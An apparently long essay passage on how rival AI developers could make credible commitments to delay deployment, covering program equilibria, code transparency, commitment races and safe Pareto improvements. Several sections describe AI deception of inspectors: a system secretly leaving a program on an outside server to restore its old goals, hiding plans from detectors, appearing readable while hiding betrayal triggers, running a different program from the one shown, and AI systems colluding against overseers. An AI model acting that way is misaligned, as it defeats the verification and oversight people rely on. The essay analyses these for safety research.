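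An AI system might rewrite itself without its developer's help. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* suggests that early advanced systems may be hard to understand, and that later ones may rebuild themselves to be more transparent if this helps them make deals. But before rebuilding itself, a system could secretly leave a program on an outside server, for example, that restores its old goals once the rival has Waited. An inspector would not find that program even by reading every line of the rebuilt system.

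The developer would therefore have to stop the system from changing its own code or using other systems to get around the rule, and inspectors would have to examine what it had done before these restrictions took effect. The restricted system couldn't repair its own faults, and might fall behind a rival that could. Any slight errors in its goals would also remain. A looser rule could allow any rewrite that came with a proof that the new version would keep the commitment. This would suit a program like DupocBot far better than a large neural network.

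### When someone else takes control

The person or system that makes a promise may not be the one that wins the race. A board could dismiss the chief executive, a government could seize the company, or the developer could train a new system from scratch. Armstrong assumes that an agent can commit its future self to a decision, for instance by leaving money in escrow or rewiring its own motives. He makes an exception if the future self has forgotten the commitment or has different preferences, and either could easily be true of a successor.

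To bind successors, the developer would have to make the winning system impossible to use without carrying out the pledge. One approach is strategic delegation, appointing an agent whose goals differ from one's own. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* gives the example of a manager whose job is to keep a company in its market, whatever happens to profits. Potential competitors can then expect the company to respond differently to a threat than if the manager cared only about profits.

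A developer could similarly build a system whose goals already combine both sides' values. The system would then have no reason to break the pledge, whoever ran the company. The rival would still have to verify the system's goals, which may be as hard as verifying the developer's own. The essay suggests training the delegate for one specific bargain while outsiders watch, but notes that enforcing the bargain in the world would probably require a more general system.

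This lock could be very harmful if the pledge turned out to be a mistake. The winner couldn't withdraw even if the loser had misrepresented its values or planned to use its half of the future to torture people. An exception for cruel rivals would help, but the winner would have an incentive to judge its rival cruel.

Finally, the developer might leave the program untouched and overrule its decision. Preventing this requires removing people's power to intervene. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* compares automatic commitments with the nuclear control systems that the Soviet Union is thought to have built during the Cold War. Sensors alone could trigger these systems, so retaliation needed very little human involvement. Oddly, the Soviet Union hardly mentioned them to outsiders, though a system can deter only those who know about it. The essay also describes how unforeseen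 details such as unusual weather have led to mistaken near-launches of nuclear weapons.

DupocBot could fail in a similar way if a corrupted file stopped it from finding a proof. It would then deploy an unsafe system while its engineers watched.

A safer lock would let people change the program's decision from Rush to Wait, but never from Wait to Rush. In the example race, this doesn't encourage the rival to Rush, because a developer whose rival Rushes still does better by Rushing, so it wouldn't switch to Wait. It would encourage the rival to Rush if the developer feared catastrophe so much that it would rather lose the race than have both sides Rush.

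Even a one-way lock has a drawback if Waiting proves to be a mistake. The developer might learn that a third company, outside the agreement, was about to deploy something far more dangerous. The developer could write an exception for this in advance, but then it would have a reason to exaggerate what the third company was doing. Alternatively, the lock could open only if both developers consented. They could then correct an error they both recognised, but each could also demand something in return for its consent. If the lock secured the pledge to share, requiring the loser's consent would give the loser little protection, because the winner's superintelligence could probably open the lock without it.

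## Whether a rival's future conduct can be read

Even an unbreakable commitment doesn't reassure a rival that can't find out what the commitment is. Proofs and simulations both assume that each developer hands over its real program, and a proof also requires the other side to understand it. Sceptics think these assumptions skip the hardest part of the problem. Nobody can read a modern AI system the way a programmer reads code, and the people who run AI companies have no source code to show. A developer can also show one program and run another.

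### Weights that nobody can read

One developer could give another a complete description of a neural network, consisting of a file of weights and a fairly short program that does arithmetic with them. But the file may contain billions of numbers, and reading them doesn't show whether the system will Rush in October.

Yudkowsky makes this complaint in *agi ruin a list of lethalities* (2022), a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be deadly. He points out that a graph of a network's attention doesn't show whether the network was planning to kill us. He also argues that training a system against a detector of bad plans partly improves its plans and partly makes its bad plans harder to detect. A developer that kept training its system until the rival's inspectors found no plan to Rush might therefore end up with a well-hidden one.

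*Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* traces the hope for readable systems to early discussions of AI safety, when many people expected advanced AI to have an elegant design based on a theory of intelligence. Progress has instead come mostly from training larger systems in more complex environments. Two such systems might understand each other no better than two people do, or even less well, because people share an evolutionary history and are adapted to living together.

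Yudkowsky expects sufficiently advanced AI systems to overcome this problem and cooperate by reasoning about each other's code. He doesn't think people could take part, because they can't reason reliably about a superintelligence's code. If there were 20 superintelligences with different goals, he would expect them to cooperate with each other but not with humanity.

An AI system that would keep a bargain has a reason to make itself easy to read. But a system that would break the bargain has an even stronger reason to look easy to read, since it would get the benefits without keeping its side. It could contain a few obscure parts that make it betray any partner who fails to understand them. Human inspectors who understood most of the system and found nothing wrong might approve it, while a much smarter reader would notice the trick.

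The inspectors can't solve this by guessing. Suppose B studies A's program, can't work out what it will do, and accepts a 50% chance that it will Wait. B would have made the same decision about a program that looked the same but was certain to Rush, so A loses nothing by submitting that program instead. B's decision has to depend, at least imperfectly, on what A's program will actually do.

### How good the reading has to be

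Suppose B Waits unless it detects a plan to Rush. If A plans to Rush, B detects this with probability d. If A plans to Wait, B has a false alarm with probability f and Rushes by mistake. The following calculation comes from no published study and rests only on the invented payoffs of the example race:

- If A Waits, it gets 45 points, or 12 if there is a false alarm, for an average of 45 − 33f.
- If A Rushes, it gets 48 points, or 15 if B detects the plan, for an average of 48 − 33d.

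Waiting is therefore at least as good as Rushing if d − f is at least 3/33, or about 9%. If B never had false alarms, it could miss nine out of ten plans to Rush and still give A a reason to Wait. The threshold is this low because A gains only 3 points by Rushing undetected and loses 33 if B responds.

The reading has to be far more accurate if the developers think that Rushing is nearly safe. Suppose the chance of a safe outcome is 0.9 unless both Rush, in which case it is 0.8, and the chances of winning are the same as before. Each developer then gets 45 points if both Wait and 40 if both Rush. A developer that Rushes alone gets 72, and its rival gets 18. The average payoff is 45 − 27f for Waiting and 72 − 32d for Rushing. With no false alarms, d must be at least 27/32, or about 84%, for Waiting to do at least as well as Rushing.

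| False alarms (f) | Detection needed in the example race (d) | Detection needed if Rushing is nearly safe (d) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9% | 84% |
| 5% | 14% | 89% |
| 10% | 19% | 93% |
| 20% | 29% | Impossible |

False alarms also harm developers that mean to Wait. Suppose each developer in the example race reads the other and independently has a false alarm 10% of the time. Each then gets an average of 42 points instead of 45, and the chance of catastrophe rises from 10% to 16%. This is still much better than a race in which both always Rush.

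A developer that wants to Rush will choose the plan that is hardest to detect, so d has to be high enough for that plan. If B catches 95% of clumsy plans but only 5% of carefully hidden ones, A should hide its plan carefully and Rush. Similarly, B gains little from reading code perfectly if A could run a different program and go undetected 95% of the time.

Several weak checks can be enough if they fail for different reasons. One check that catches 3% of plans with no false alarms is too weak for the example race, but four independent checks like it would together catch about 11%. If all four missed the same plans, they would still catch only 3%.

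Better tools for understanding neural networks would make a plan to Rush easier to detect. They would also help each developer find faults in its own system. That would make Rushing safer and might bring the payoffs closer to those of the second race, where detection has to be much better. Progress in reading AI systems may therefore not make this kind of agreement easier.

Sceptics make a similar point about bargains between people and a powerful AI system. Anyone who understood the system well enough to know it would keep a bargain could probably build a system that was safe without one. The objection is weaker for an agreement between two developers, because one developer's ability to build a safe system doesn't stop the other from deploying a dangerous one.

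### When partial information is useless

In practice, B might know something about A's program without knowing all of it. For example, B might be able to ask A's program questions, or know only which family of models it belongs to. Duclaux and colleagues describe such cases with a transparency map. For each program A might submit, the map gives the belief that B's program receives as input. A belief is a list of programs A might have submitted, with a probability for each.

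Under full transparency, the belief always assigns 100% probability to the program A submitted. If the belief is the same whatever A submits, B's program gets no information about A's, and choosing a program amounts to choosing an action in the original game.

Duclaux and colleagues adapt DupocBot to this setting. For each program on the list, the adapted DupocBot searches for a proof that the listed program would Wait if told exactly which program it was facing. It adds up the probabilities of the programs for which it finds a proof, and Waits if the total is at least α, a number that represents its caution. Suppose it finds proofs for programs with a total probability of 80%, and the other 20% belongs to a program that always Rushes. It Waits if α is 0.8 and Rushes if α is 0.9. Unlike the original DupocBot, it can Wait while its rival Rushes, because A might have submitted the program that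 always Rushes.

Partial information does not help if a player can change what its program does without changing what its rival sees. More precisely, a player has undetectable deviations if, for any program it might submit, any belief that program might receive, and any action, some program takes that action when it receives that belief and looks the same to the rival as the submitted program.

Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players have undetectable deviations, the program game has the same equilibrium outcomes as the original game, at least when players don't choose their programs at random. In the example race, the argument goes like this:

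1. Suppose A and B submit programs that both Wait.
2. A can replace its program with one that looks the same to B but Rushes.
3. B's program receives the same belief as before, so it still Waits.
4. A now gets 48 points instead of 45, so the original pair of programs wasn't an equilibrium.

That leaves both developers Rushing, as in the original game.

In the example race, the agreement fails if even one developer is unreadable, even if the other publishes all its code. Duclaux and colleagues also show that if only A can deviate undetected, A's action in equilibrium must be its best response to B's action. In the example race, A's best response is always to Rush. B would get 12 points by Waiting and can get at least 15 by submitting a program that always Rushes, so B Rushes too.

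Inspectors should therefore look for facts that would have to be different if A planned to Rush. Knowing A's programming language doesn't help, because A could use the same language to write a program that Rushes.

The theorem's condition is quite strict, though. With two actions, every group of programs that look alike to B has to contain at least two programs, so if there are eight programs, B's program can receive at most four different beliefs. With five or more, there is at least one change of action that A can't hide. That may not be enough to make both developers Wait, but the theorem no longer rules out that outcome.

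### Experiments with partial information

Duclaux and colleagues also studied how much transparency is needed for cooperation in a population of eight simple programs. DupocBot and CupodBot search for proofs, one program always cooperates, and another always defects. The remaining four run their opponent against simple test programs and choose an action based on the results. In each game, each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets −1.

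Duclaux and colleagues measure transparency by how much of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity a signal removes on average. It takes three yes-or-no questions to identify one of eight equally likely programs, so a signal with a transparency of 0.5 gives as much information as one and a half questions. They tried behavioural signals and code signals. When a program misidentifies its opponent, it is most likely to mistake it for one that acts similarly against the other programs if the signal is behavioural, or for one with similar code if it is a code signal.

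For each level of caution, they increased transparency from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01 and calculated all the equilibria. They also simulated populations in which programs with above-average payoffs become more common. The table shows the lowest transparency at which full cooperation was an equilibrium.

| Caution (α) | Behavioural signals | Code signals |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
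| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The shift from defection to cooperation is sudden. With behavioural signals and a caution of 0.8, mutual defection is the only equilibrium outcome at a transparency of 0.47, but at 0.48 full cooperation becomes possible and every simulated population reaches it. Below the thresholds, nearly all populations end in mutual defection. The exceptions are a few narrow ranges where populations keep cycling and both players cooperate about 20% of the time.

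These results support the idea that partial information can be enough, but the thresholds don't carry over to the AI race. By the earlier arithmetic, the experiment's payoffs require d − f to be at least 1/3, compared with 1/11 in the example race. The experiment's programs come from a fixed list, so nobody can write a new one to produce a misleading signal, as a developer that wanted to Rush would try to do. The thresholds also depend on the open question about proof lengths. If the answer differs from the one assumed in the table, high transparency still leads to full cooperation, but there is no longer a single threshold.

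Duclaux and colleagues are mainly worried that the same transparency could help AI systems collude against the people or systems that oversee them.

### Judging a rival by its similarity

A program might be able to cooperate without understanding how its rival works. Duclaux and colleagues describe an approach that Oesterheld and four co-authors proposed in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2023). Each program receives a single number that measures how similar the two programs are, and uses it to set its probability of cooperating. CliqueBot cooperates only with exact copies of itself, but this approach allows for degrees of similarity, so an extra comment in the code need not prevent cooperation.

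In the example race, suppose that A's program always Waits if the programs are the same, and that the number measures how much more often B's program Rushes. If B raises its chance of Rushing by 11 percentage points, it gains an average of 0.33 points. If A's program responds by raising its own chance of Rushing by only 1 percentage point, B loses the same 0.33 points. B therefore gains nothing by deviating as long as A's program responds at least this strongly, and neither program has to prove anything.

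If the similarity score compares the text of the two programs, B could replace "Wait" with "Rush" in one line and still appear almost identical. If it compares their behaviour on test inputs, B's program could match the other on those inputs and Rush on all others without being detected. A useful score would have to reflect the few differences that matter for deployment.

If two developers build their systems from the same base model, the systems might start out very similar. But each developer would then train its system further, and a little extra training could change the decision to deploy while leaving most other behaviour the same.

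### Language models that read and write programs

Short programs in ordinary code are much easier to read than weights, and language models can already help read them. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested models on 239 strategies from a public library for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. They showed each model a strategy's code and asked whether the strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. They ran the strategies to determine the correct answers.

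A model might recognise a well-known strategy by its name, so Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also tested versions without comments or informative class names, and versions in which every name was a meaningless string. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for some of the models. They told the last three to reason step by step, while o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 reason before answering without being told to.

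| Model | Original code | Comments and class names hidden | All names scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6% | 88.0% | 84.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.6% | 84.2% | 83.4% |
| Kimi K2 | 86.7% | 85.9% | 83.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.1% | 85.1% | 83.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | 75.1% | 75.1% | 65.6% |

The best models didn't rely much on names. Reasoning helped some models a lot. Mistral Small, for example, got 40.2% of the original strategies right without it and 79.7% with it. Models made more mistakes about strategies that involve chance. These are all models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones can probably do better.

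Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner report overall accuracy, which doesn't separate missed defections from false alarms. Suppose a model detected 88% of defectors and wrongly flagged 12% of cooperators. The difference is 76 percentage points, far more than the example race requires. If Rushing were nearly safe, the same model wouldn't be good enough, because at that false alarm rate it would have to detect about 95% of plans to Rush. The test was also easier than the real task, since nobody wrote the strategies to deceive a language model.

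In another experiment, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had two agents based on Kimi K2 each write a program that could read the other program's code. The programs then played ten rounds of either the repeated prisoner's dilemma or the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid collecting coins. A player gains 1 point by taking a coin of its own colour and loses 2 if the other player takes one. The agents did this ten times, and before writing each new program they could see the other agent's previous one and the results so far.

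Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner told some agents only to maximise their score, others to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and a third group to use deception if it helped. The third group made the most attempts to exploit opponents and was the only one to use feints, but it didn't score much more than its opponents. The agents that avoided deception mostly relied on countermeasures and did most of the direct imitation.

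This is mildly encouraging, but the deceptive agents faced opponents that could study their code and write a new program for the next round. A developer that deceives its rival in the AI race may never face it again. All the agents also used the same model, so the results don't cover the case that worries Yudkowsky, in which an agent is much smarter than the one reading its code.

Readable code doesn't guarantee cooperation. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner note that in earlier work, transparent agents trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful actions, failed to reach a cooperative equilibrium.

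### Whether the program shown is the one that runs

Suppose A gives B a short program, and B understands every line and can see that it will Wait. B still has to find out whether A is running it. Open-source game theory usually assumes that the program a player shows is the one it runs.

A cryptographic hash is a simple solution to part of the problem. It is a short string of characters computed from a file, and it is practically impossible to make a different file with the same hash. If A publishes the hash of its program in January, B can check in October whether the file A shows B is the same one. This works equally well for a huge file of weights that nobody understands, but it doesn't show which file A's computers are using.

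B could also send questions to the running system and compare its answers with those of the copy B inspected. This would catch a crude substitution, but A could use the inspected system to answer B's questions and another system for its real work. Small numerical differences between computers can also change a model's answers, so B would have to tolerate some mismatches.

Some chips can sign a report of the software they have loaded. B then has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and someone has to stop A from tampering with the chip. Cryptographic methods can also prove that an answer came from a particular set of weights without revealing the weights. Generating such a proof takes much more computing than generating the answer, so proving everything a large model does would take a very large amount of computing.

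At best, these methods show that a particular computer ran the approved program. A could still have another system in a data centre that B doesn't know about, or an offline copy set to start on a certain date. A trusted third party could run the approved system on its own servers, but it would know only what happened on those servers. To rule out a hidden system, B would also need ordinary monitoring of A's computers and staff.

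More capable AI systems might find better ways to verify each other, or better ways to fake the evidence. It is hard to predict which would improve faster.

### People and companies as parties

A chief executive can't show a rival a file that determines what she will do later. She may not know herself, since a sincere plan to Wait can change when a rival gets ahead or investors lose patience. Company bylaws are easier to read, but their effect depends on how people interpret them and whether they obey them.

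The parties may not need anything as precise as source code, however. Suppose B's executives know A's executives well enough to detect 30% of plans to Rush, with false alarms 10% of the time. This difference of 20 percentage points is enough in the example race, though it would be useless if Rushing were nearly safe. But A's executives know whom they have to fool, and they could also keep the plan from the people who deal with B.

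A short program that controlled deployment would be easier to read than an executive's mind or an AI system's weights, but B would still have to trust the safety scores that the program received. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* discusses a similar idea, an AI system made of separate modules that others can inspect one at a time. According to the essay, the modules of a capable system probably would not be separate enough, because the system could use a trustworthy module in an underhanded way.

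The essay also suggests that AI systems that can't read each other could jointly build a much more capable system to judge whether each of them would keep a commitment. No single system could easily bias a judge they all built together. The judge might need to be vastly more capable than the systems it judges. For comparison, people have mapped the connections between the 302 neurons of a tiny worm and still can't explain most of how it works.

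Two developers trying to delay dangerous AI would undermine that goal by first building a judge more powerful than either of their systems. A judge that was good only at reading programs might be safer, if it is possible to build one.

Relying on intermediaries takes less effort. If A can read B because their systems share many modules, and B trusts C because of their shared history, B can help A and C reach an agreement. But each extra step loses information. If B detects 60% of C's plans to Rush and warns A about 60% of those, A hears about only 36% of C's plans to Rush.

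Finally, each developer could have its own AI system read the code of the other's system. Yudkowsky's objection that people can't follow the code of a superintelligence would matter less if they had a system they could trust to read it for them. But a developer that could trust its system to do this would already have solved part of the problem that Waiting is supposed to give it time to solve.

Leake's sharing pledge largely avoids this difficulty because a superintelligence makes the judgment after the race. Sceptics argue that a powerful AI system has no reason to reward people who released it on a guess, because they would have released it whether or not it was going to share. The pledge doesn't rely on such a guess, but it works only if B had a real chance of building an aligned superintelligence that could have judged A.

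## Which agreement the parties would reach, and who commits first

If both developers can bind themselves and read each other's programs perfectly, they can both Wait, but they still might not. Many other pairs of programs are also equilibria, and the developers may disagree about which pair to aim for.

### What the folk theorem allows

In 2004, before the folk theorem for simulation-based programs, Tennenholtz proved a counterpart for program games in general. As Cooper and colleagues state it, some pair of programs in equilibrium produces a given set of payoffs if and only if the players can bring about those payoffs by each choosing an action, possibly at random, and each player gets at least its minimax payoff. A player's minimax payoff is the lowest payoff the others can hold it to.

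One half of the proof generalises CliqueBot. Each program plays its part of the agreement if the other program is the one they agreed on, and otherwise holds the other player to its minimax payoff. Neither player gains by deviating, because the agreement already gives each at least its minimax payoff.

In the example race, the minimax payoff is 15. Suppose B always Waits and A Rushes with probability r. A then gets 45 + 3r and B gets 45 − 33r, which is at least 15 as long as r is no more than 10/11. All of these agreements are program equilibria:

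| Agreement | A's payoff | B's payoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always Wait | 45 | 45 | 10% |
| A Rushes half the time, B always Waits | 46.5 | 28.5 | 25% |
| A Rushes 90% of the time, B always Waits | 47.7 | 15.3 | 37% |
| Each Rushes half the time | 30 | 30 | 40% |
| Both always Rush | 15 | 15 | 70% |

The last of these is easier to escape than it looks. If A expects B's program to Rush whatever happens, A gets 15 points whether it submits DupocBot or a program that always Rushes, and submitting DupocBot gains it 30 points if B turns out to have submitted DupocBot too. DupocBot does worse than a program that always Rushes only if B Waits unconditionally, and then by just 3 points.

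The lopsided agreements aren't very tempting here either. If A insists on Rushing 90% of the time, it gets 47.7 if B accepts and 15 if B refuses. If B would certainly accept equal terms, A gains by insisting only if it is more than about 92% sure that B will give in. Developers would have much more to bargain over if they were also dividing the prize.

### When developers expect different things

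Under Leake's sharing pledge, the developers have no program to read during the race, so the pledge relies heavily on what they expect of each other. One commenter objected that a developer will race if it starts out believing that its rival would punish it for holding back or wouldn't reward it enough. The developer might doubt that the rival is rational, for example, or think that the rival's leaders won't have the power to share.

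The less A values half the prize relative to the whole, the more it has to trust B before keeping the pledge. Suppose A thinks B will Wait and share with probability t, and will otherwise Rush. With square-root values, A gets 63.6 points if both Wait and share, so Waiting is better for A if t is above about 16%. If half the prize is worth only 55% of the whole to A, t has to be above 67%. In that case, two developers who were willing to keep the pledge would both Rush if each thought the other had a 50% chance of keeping it. Each would see the other Rush and probably conclude that it had been right to doubt the other.

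Reading code doesn't remove this problem, because each developer has to choose its program before it sees the rival's. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) gives an example in which two people have AI assistants arrange a meeting. Each person has a different favourite time, worth 3 points to them and 1 to the other. A third time is worth 1 point to each. If the assistants choose different times, the meeting doesn't happen and both people get 0.

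Suppose each person expects the other to submit an accommodating program, which proposes its owner's favourite meeting time but accepts another time if the other program never changes its proposal. The best reply is a program that never changes its proposal. Both people reason this way and submit such programs, so they don't meet, even though each program can read every line of the other. DiGiovanni and colleagues call this a subjective equilibrium. Each person has chosen the best program given their beliefs, but those beliefs are wrong.

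### A race to commit

Suppose the developers can also bind whoever wins to divide the prize, and both value a share in proportion to its size. If both Wait, they have an average of 90 points to divide. Each can either insist on two thirds of the prize or be willing to accept as little as one third. If both insist, they reach no agreement and both Rush. The table gives A's payoff first.

| | B insists | B accepts |
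|---|---|---|
| A insists | 15, 15 | 60, 30 |
| A accepts | 30, 60 | 45, 45 |

This is a game of chicken, and the developer that binds itself first has a large advantage:

1. A binds itself to insist before it learns anything about B's program.
2. B reads A's program. It can accept and get 30 points, or insist and get 15, so it accepts. A gets 60.
3. If A had read B's program first and found that B was certain to insist, A would have had to settle for 30.
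4. B can work all this out too, so it also wants to bind itself before reading A's program.
5. If both do this, neither can back down. Both Rush, each gets 15, and the chance of catastrophe is 70%.

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, describes the general pattern for agents that look only at the consequences of their choices and don't care how the situation arose. Such agents give in to credible threats, and they make threats whenever they expect the other side to give in. He adds that being "first" depends on what each agent knows rather than on the clock. If B binds itself on Monday and A on Tuesday, A loses nothing by being late as long as it hasn't yet found out what B did.

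An announcement that A would insist on two thirds would be no more believable than an unenforced promise to Wait, but a binding, readable program makes the threat believable. Developers can therefore use the same kind of program to promise to Wait or to threaten to Rush unless they get their way, and they benefit from writing the threat early. They might fix their terms before they know much about their rival or how dangerous their own systems are, even though Waiting was meant to give them time to learn.

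Insisting is a reasonable gamble in this game if A thinks B is less than 50% likely to insist. If each developer thinks the other is 40% likely to insist, both will insist, which leads to the worst outcome even though neither miscalculated.

### Rules of fairness can clash too

Developers who each commit to a fair division and refuse anything worse could still end up in conflict if they define fairness differently. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that make roughly this kind of commitment. Each thinks about game theory for a while and then rewrites itself to punish bullies, but one counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Years later they meet and end up in all-out war.

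The Nash solution maximises the product of the two sides' gains over having no deal. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the largest gain it could hope for. When the developers value the prize the same way and have equal chances, both solutions divide it equally. But suppose A values resources in proportion to their amount and B in proportion to the square root of that amount, and that without a deal both Rush. The Nash solution then gives A about 65.7% of the prize, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives it about 63.7%. If A demands its share under the Nash solution and B demands its share under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, their demands add up to 102% of the prize, and both Rush if neither can back down.

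One objection to worrying about commitment races is that threats and costly fights are fairly rare in human society. Kokotajlo replies that an AI system could make a drastic lifelong commitment just by changing its code, which people can't do, and that others would find the commitment easier to believe. Some systems might also be harder to retaliate against than people. He adds that people do threaten and fight each other, especially where there is no government. He isn't certain that commitment races will be a big problem, but he thinks the stakes justify much more work on preventing them.

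### Commitments that take the rival into account

A conditional commitment could avoid the worst outcome if one developer's program insisted on two thirds but gave way to a rival that was certain to insist. This is the accommodating program from the meeting example, and it gives the rival a reason to commit to insisting. A developer that fears exploitation will therefore leave the condition out.

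Updateless decision theory seems to offer better protection. If an updateless developer's best policy at the start was to refuse a third of the prize, it keeps refusing even after it reads that the rival will insist on the other two thirds. A rival that foresees this has no reason to insist. But Kokotajlo points out that becoming updateless is like making many commitments at once, so agents have a strong incentive to do it as early as possible, perhaps before they have thought it through.

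Defenders reply that an updateless agent doesn't have to settle its policy in a hurry. It can later correct a foolish commitment, such as one that overlooked a reasonable rule of fairness, by asking what a wiser version of its earlier self would have chosen. This helps with carelessness but not with the incentive that drives the race, which is to keep one's own demand from depending on the rival's. Two updateless developers both avoid responding to each other's demands, because responding would weaken their bargaining positions. They therefore still face the original game of chicken, and each chooses according to its starting beliefs. If each started out believing there was a 40% chance that the other would insist, they both insist.

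Two updateless developers that reasoned exactly alike, like the psychological twins, would both accept. Besides sharing a decision theory, they would need similar starting beliefs and a similar understanding of the situation, and an AI system built by a rival company or state might have neither.

### Conceding a little when demands clash

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025), a post about artificial superintelligence (ASI), argues that advanced AI could handle commitment races, mainly because there isn't much hurry. An agent has to choose its commitment before it reads the other side's, but it can delay reading for as long as it likes and think carefully in the meantime. According to the post, two superintelligences would each anticipate the other's biases and pick demands that are almost compatible.

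For the small clashes that remain, the post proposes a graduated penalty. Suppose each side has committed to taking 51% of a pie. Each destroys whatever the other takes above 49%, then destroys another half a percentage point of the other's share for every point by which its own final share falls short of 51%. Each side ends up with 47%, so they waste 6% of the pie instead of all of it. The second penalty discourages gambling. Without it, a side could demand 70% in the hope of meeting an opponent who gives in, and still get 49% against everyone else.

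The same rule would work well for the clash between the two ideas of fairness. A would get 61.7% of the prize and B 32.3%, which is worth about 56 points to A and 51 to B, and both would Wait. But the rule works only if the demands are already close. If both developers demand two thirds, their demands overlap by a third of the prize. Each percentage point of overlap wastes 3% of the prize, so they would lose all of it, and they would have done better by Rushing and getting 15 points each.

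The post's author later found what they called a potentially fatal flaw. An agent using the rule could add an exception and give in to any rival that became immovable before learning of the exception. This seems harmless, because the exception can't have encouraged the rival to become immovable. But if many agents reason like this, an agent can again gain by becoming immovable, as long as it does so early, before it learns of their exceptions. A commenter argued that refusing to give in can still deter the earlier decision to become immovable. The author thought this might be right, but was no longer sure that races to commit first end fairly. They now recommend the rule mainly as a way to stop small overlaps from turning into disasters.

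Under a gentler rule, each side falls back in small steps to other offers when its first one fails. Every new offer is worse for the side that makes it and slightly worse for the other side too, so neither gains by starting with a greedier offer. The two sides eventually reach a deal that wastes some value but is better than a fight. However, both have to adopt the rule, and a developer that is confident its rival will give in may prefer to keep the threat of a fight.

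Some people expect advanced AI systems to reach an agreement anyway, which is plausible for superintelligences that meet for the first time. Humans make threats and rash commitments, and their societies still mostly function. An AI system could also deliberately avoid thinking about what rivals might commit to until it had found a good way of bargaining. Two developers in a race are in a different position, because they already know a lot about each other, have a deadline, and would have to settle their terms before either had a superintelligence to ask.

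### Improvements that are safe whatever would have happened

In 2022, Oesterheld and Conitzer proposed a remedy, the safe Pareto improvement, that doesn't require anyone to settle who should get more. A Pareto improvement makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off. It is safe if this holds no matter how the parties would have behaved without it. DiGiovanni and colleagues illustrate the idea with two parties that would go to war over some territory. They could instead hold a lottery that gives each the same chance of getting the territory as it would have had of winning the war. In the example race, two developers that were about to Rush could both Wait instead, and each would still have an even chance of winning.

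DiGiovanni and colleagues build this into programs that renegotiate. Such a program works as follows:

1. Work out what the two developers' original programs would do against each other.
2. Look up a replacement for that outcome that would leave neither developer worse off.
3. If the other program has the same replacement, carry it out.
4. Otherwise, do what the original program would have done.

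A developer provably never expects to lose by adding these renegotiation steps, as long as it is certain that its rival's program won't punish it for being willing to renegotiate. But the developers could easily disagree about the replacement, which would bring back the original dispute.

In their solution, each program lists a set of acceptable replacements, which can depend on the other program. If the sets overlap, a fixed rule picks one of the best outcomes in the overlap. Suppose A and B both insist on two thirds of the prize. A's program accepts any replacement in which B gets at most 30 points, and B's program accepts any in which A gets at most 30. The best outcome on both lists gives each developer 30 points. Both Wait, each gets a third of the prize, and the last third goes to neither. The developers get twice as much as they would by Rushing, and the chance of catastrophe falls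 from 70% to 10%.

DiGiovanni and colleagues call these 30 points the Pareto meet minimum, the lowest payoff a player gets in any efficient outcome (one that nobody can improve on without hurting someone else). They prove that, given certain beliefs, players do at least as well in expectation by always being willing to accept this floor, because a rival gains nothing by holding out. If A is certain to insist, B gets 30 by holding out until they renegotiate, and would have got the same 30 by giving in. DiGiovanni and colleagues also show that players can't count on anything better than the floor.

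This is probably the most promising of the remedies, but the floor can be very low. It is 30 points here only because a third was the smallest share available. If the developers could divide the prize in any proportion, each would get nothing in one of the efficient outcomes. The floor would then be zero, which is less than the 15 points a developer can get by Rushing.

The floor could also change how hard the developers bargain. Without it, B should insist only if it thinks A will insist less than half the time. With it, a clash gives B 30 points instead of 15, so insisting is never worse than accepting. If B finds out about the floor before choosing its demand, it has no reason to accept, and A may get 30 points instead of 60. DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that a player is certain its rival's program won't respond to the floor in a way that hurts the player. A developer that expects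 its rival to back down might not be certain of this.

### Keeping the incentives the same

Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, look for improvements that leave every incentive unchanged. They start from the gap in the folk theorem, which shows that players can reach any of many agreements. To accept a particular one, however, players may have to agree on what would happen without it. If A and B each expect the other to give in, each expects 60 points, and no division of 90 points gives them both that much. Each player also has a motive to claim to expect this even if they don't.

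In their scheme, the players first commit to turning each pair of symbolic moves into particular actions and payments. They then make those moves, for example by writing "insist" or "accept". The resulting payoffs must be the original ones with each player's payoffs multiplied by a positive number and then raised or lowered by a fixed amount. Since the new game has the same structure as the old one, the players should play it the same way, an assumption that *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) states formally. If every outcome is at least as good as the one it replaces, and some are better, all the players can agree to the scheme without agreeing on who would have backed down.

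This can't help with the game of thirds. Three of its outcomes already share out all 90 points, so raising one developer's payoff there would lower the other's. Any rescaling must therefore leave payoffs of 60, 45 and 30 unchanged, and then it also leaves 15 unchanged. Sauerberg and Oesterheld find the same for ordinary symmetric chicken, even when the players can pay each other.

Bringing in an outsider avoids this problem. In the game of thirds, the developers would commit to Waiting even if both insist. To keep the incentives the same, each would then receive only 15 points, a sixth of the prize, and the outsider would receive the other 60. The developers sell the outsider the right to those 60 points beforehand. If the outsider thinks each developer will insist half the time, the chance that both do is 25% and the right is worth 15 points. Each developer gains 7.5 points from the sale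 whatever happens, and the chance of catastrophe stays at 10%.

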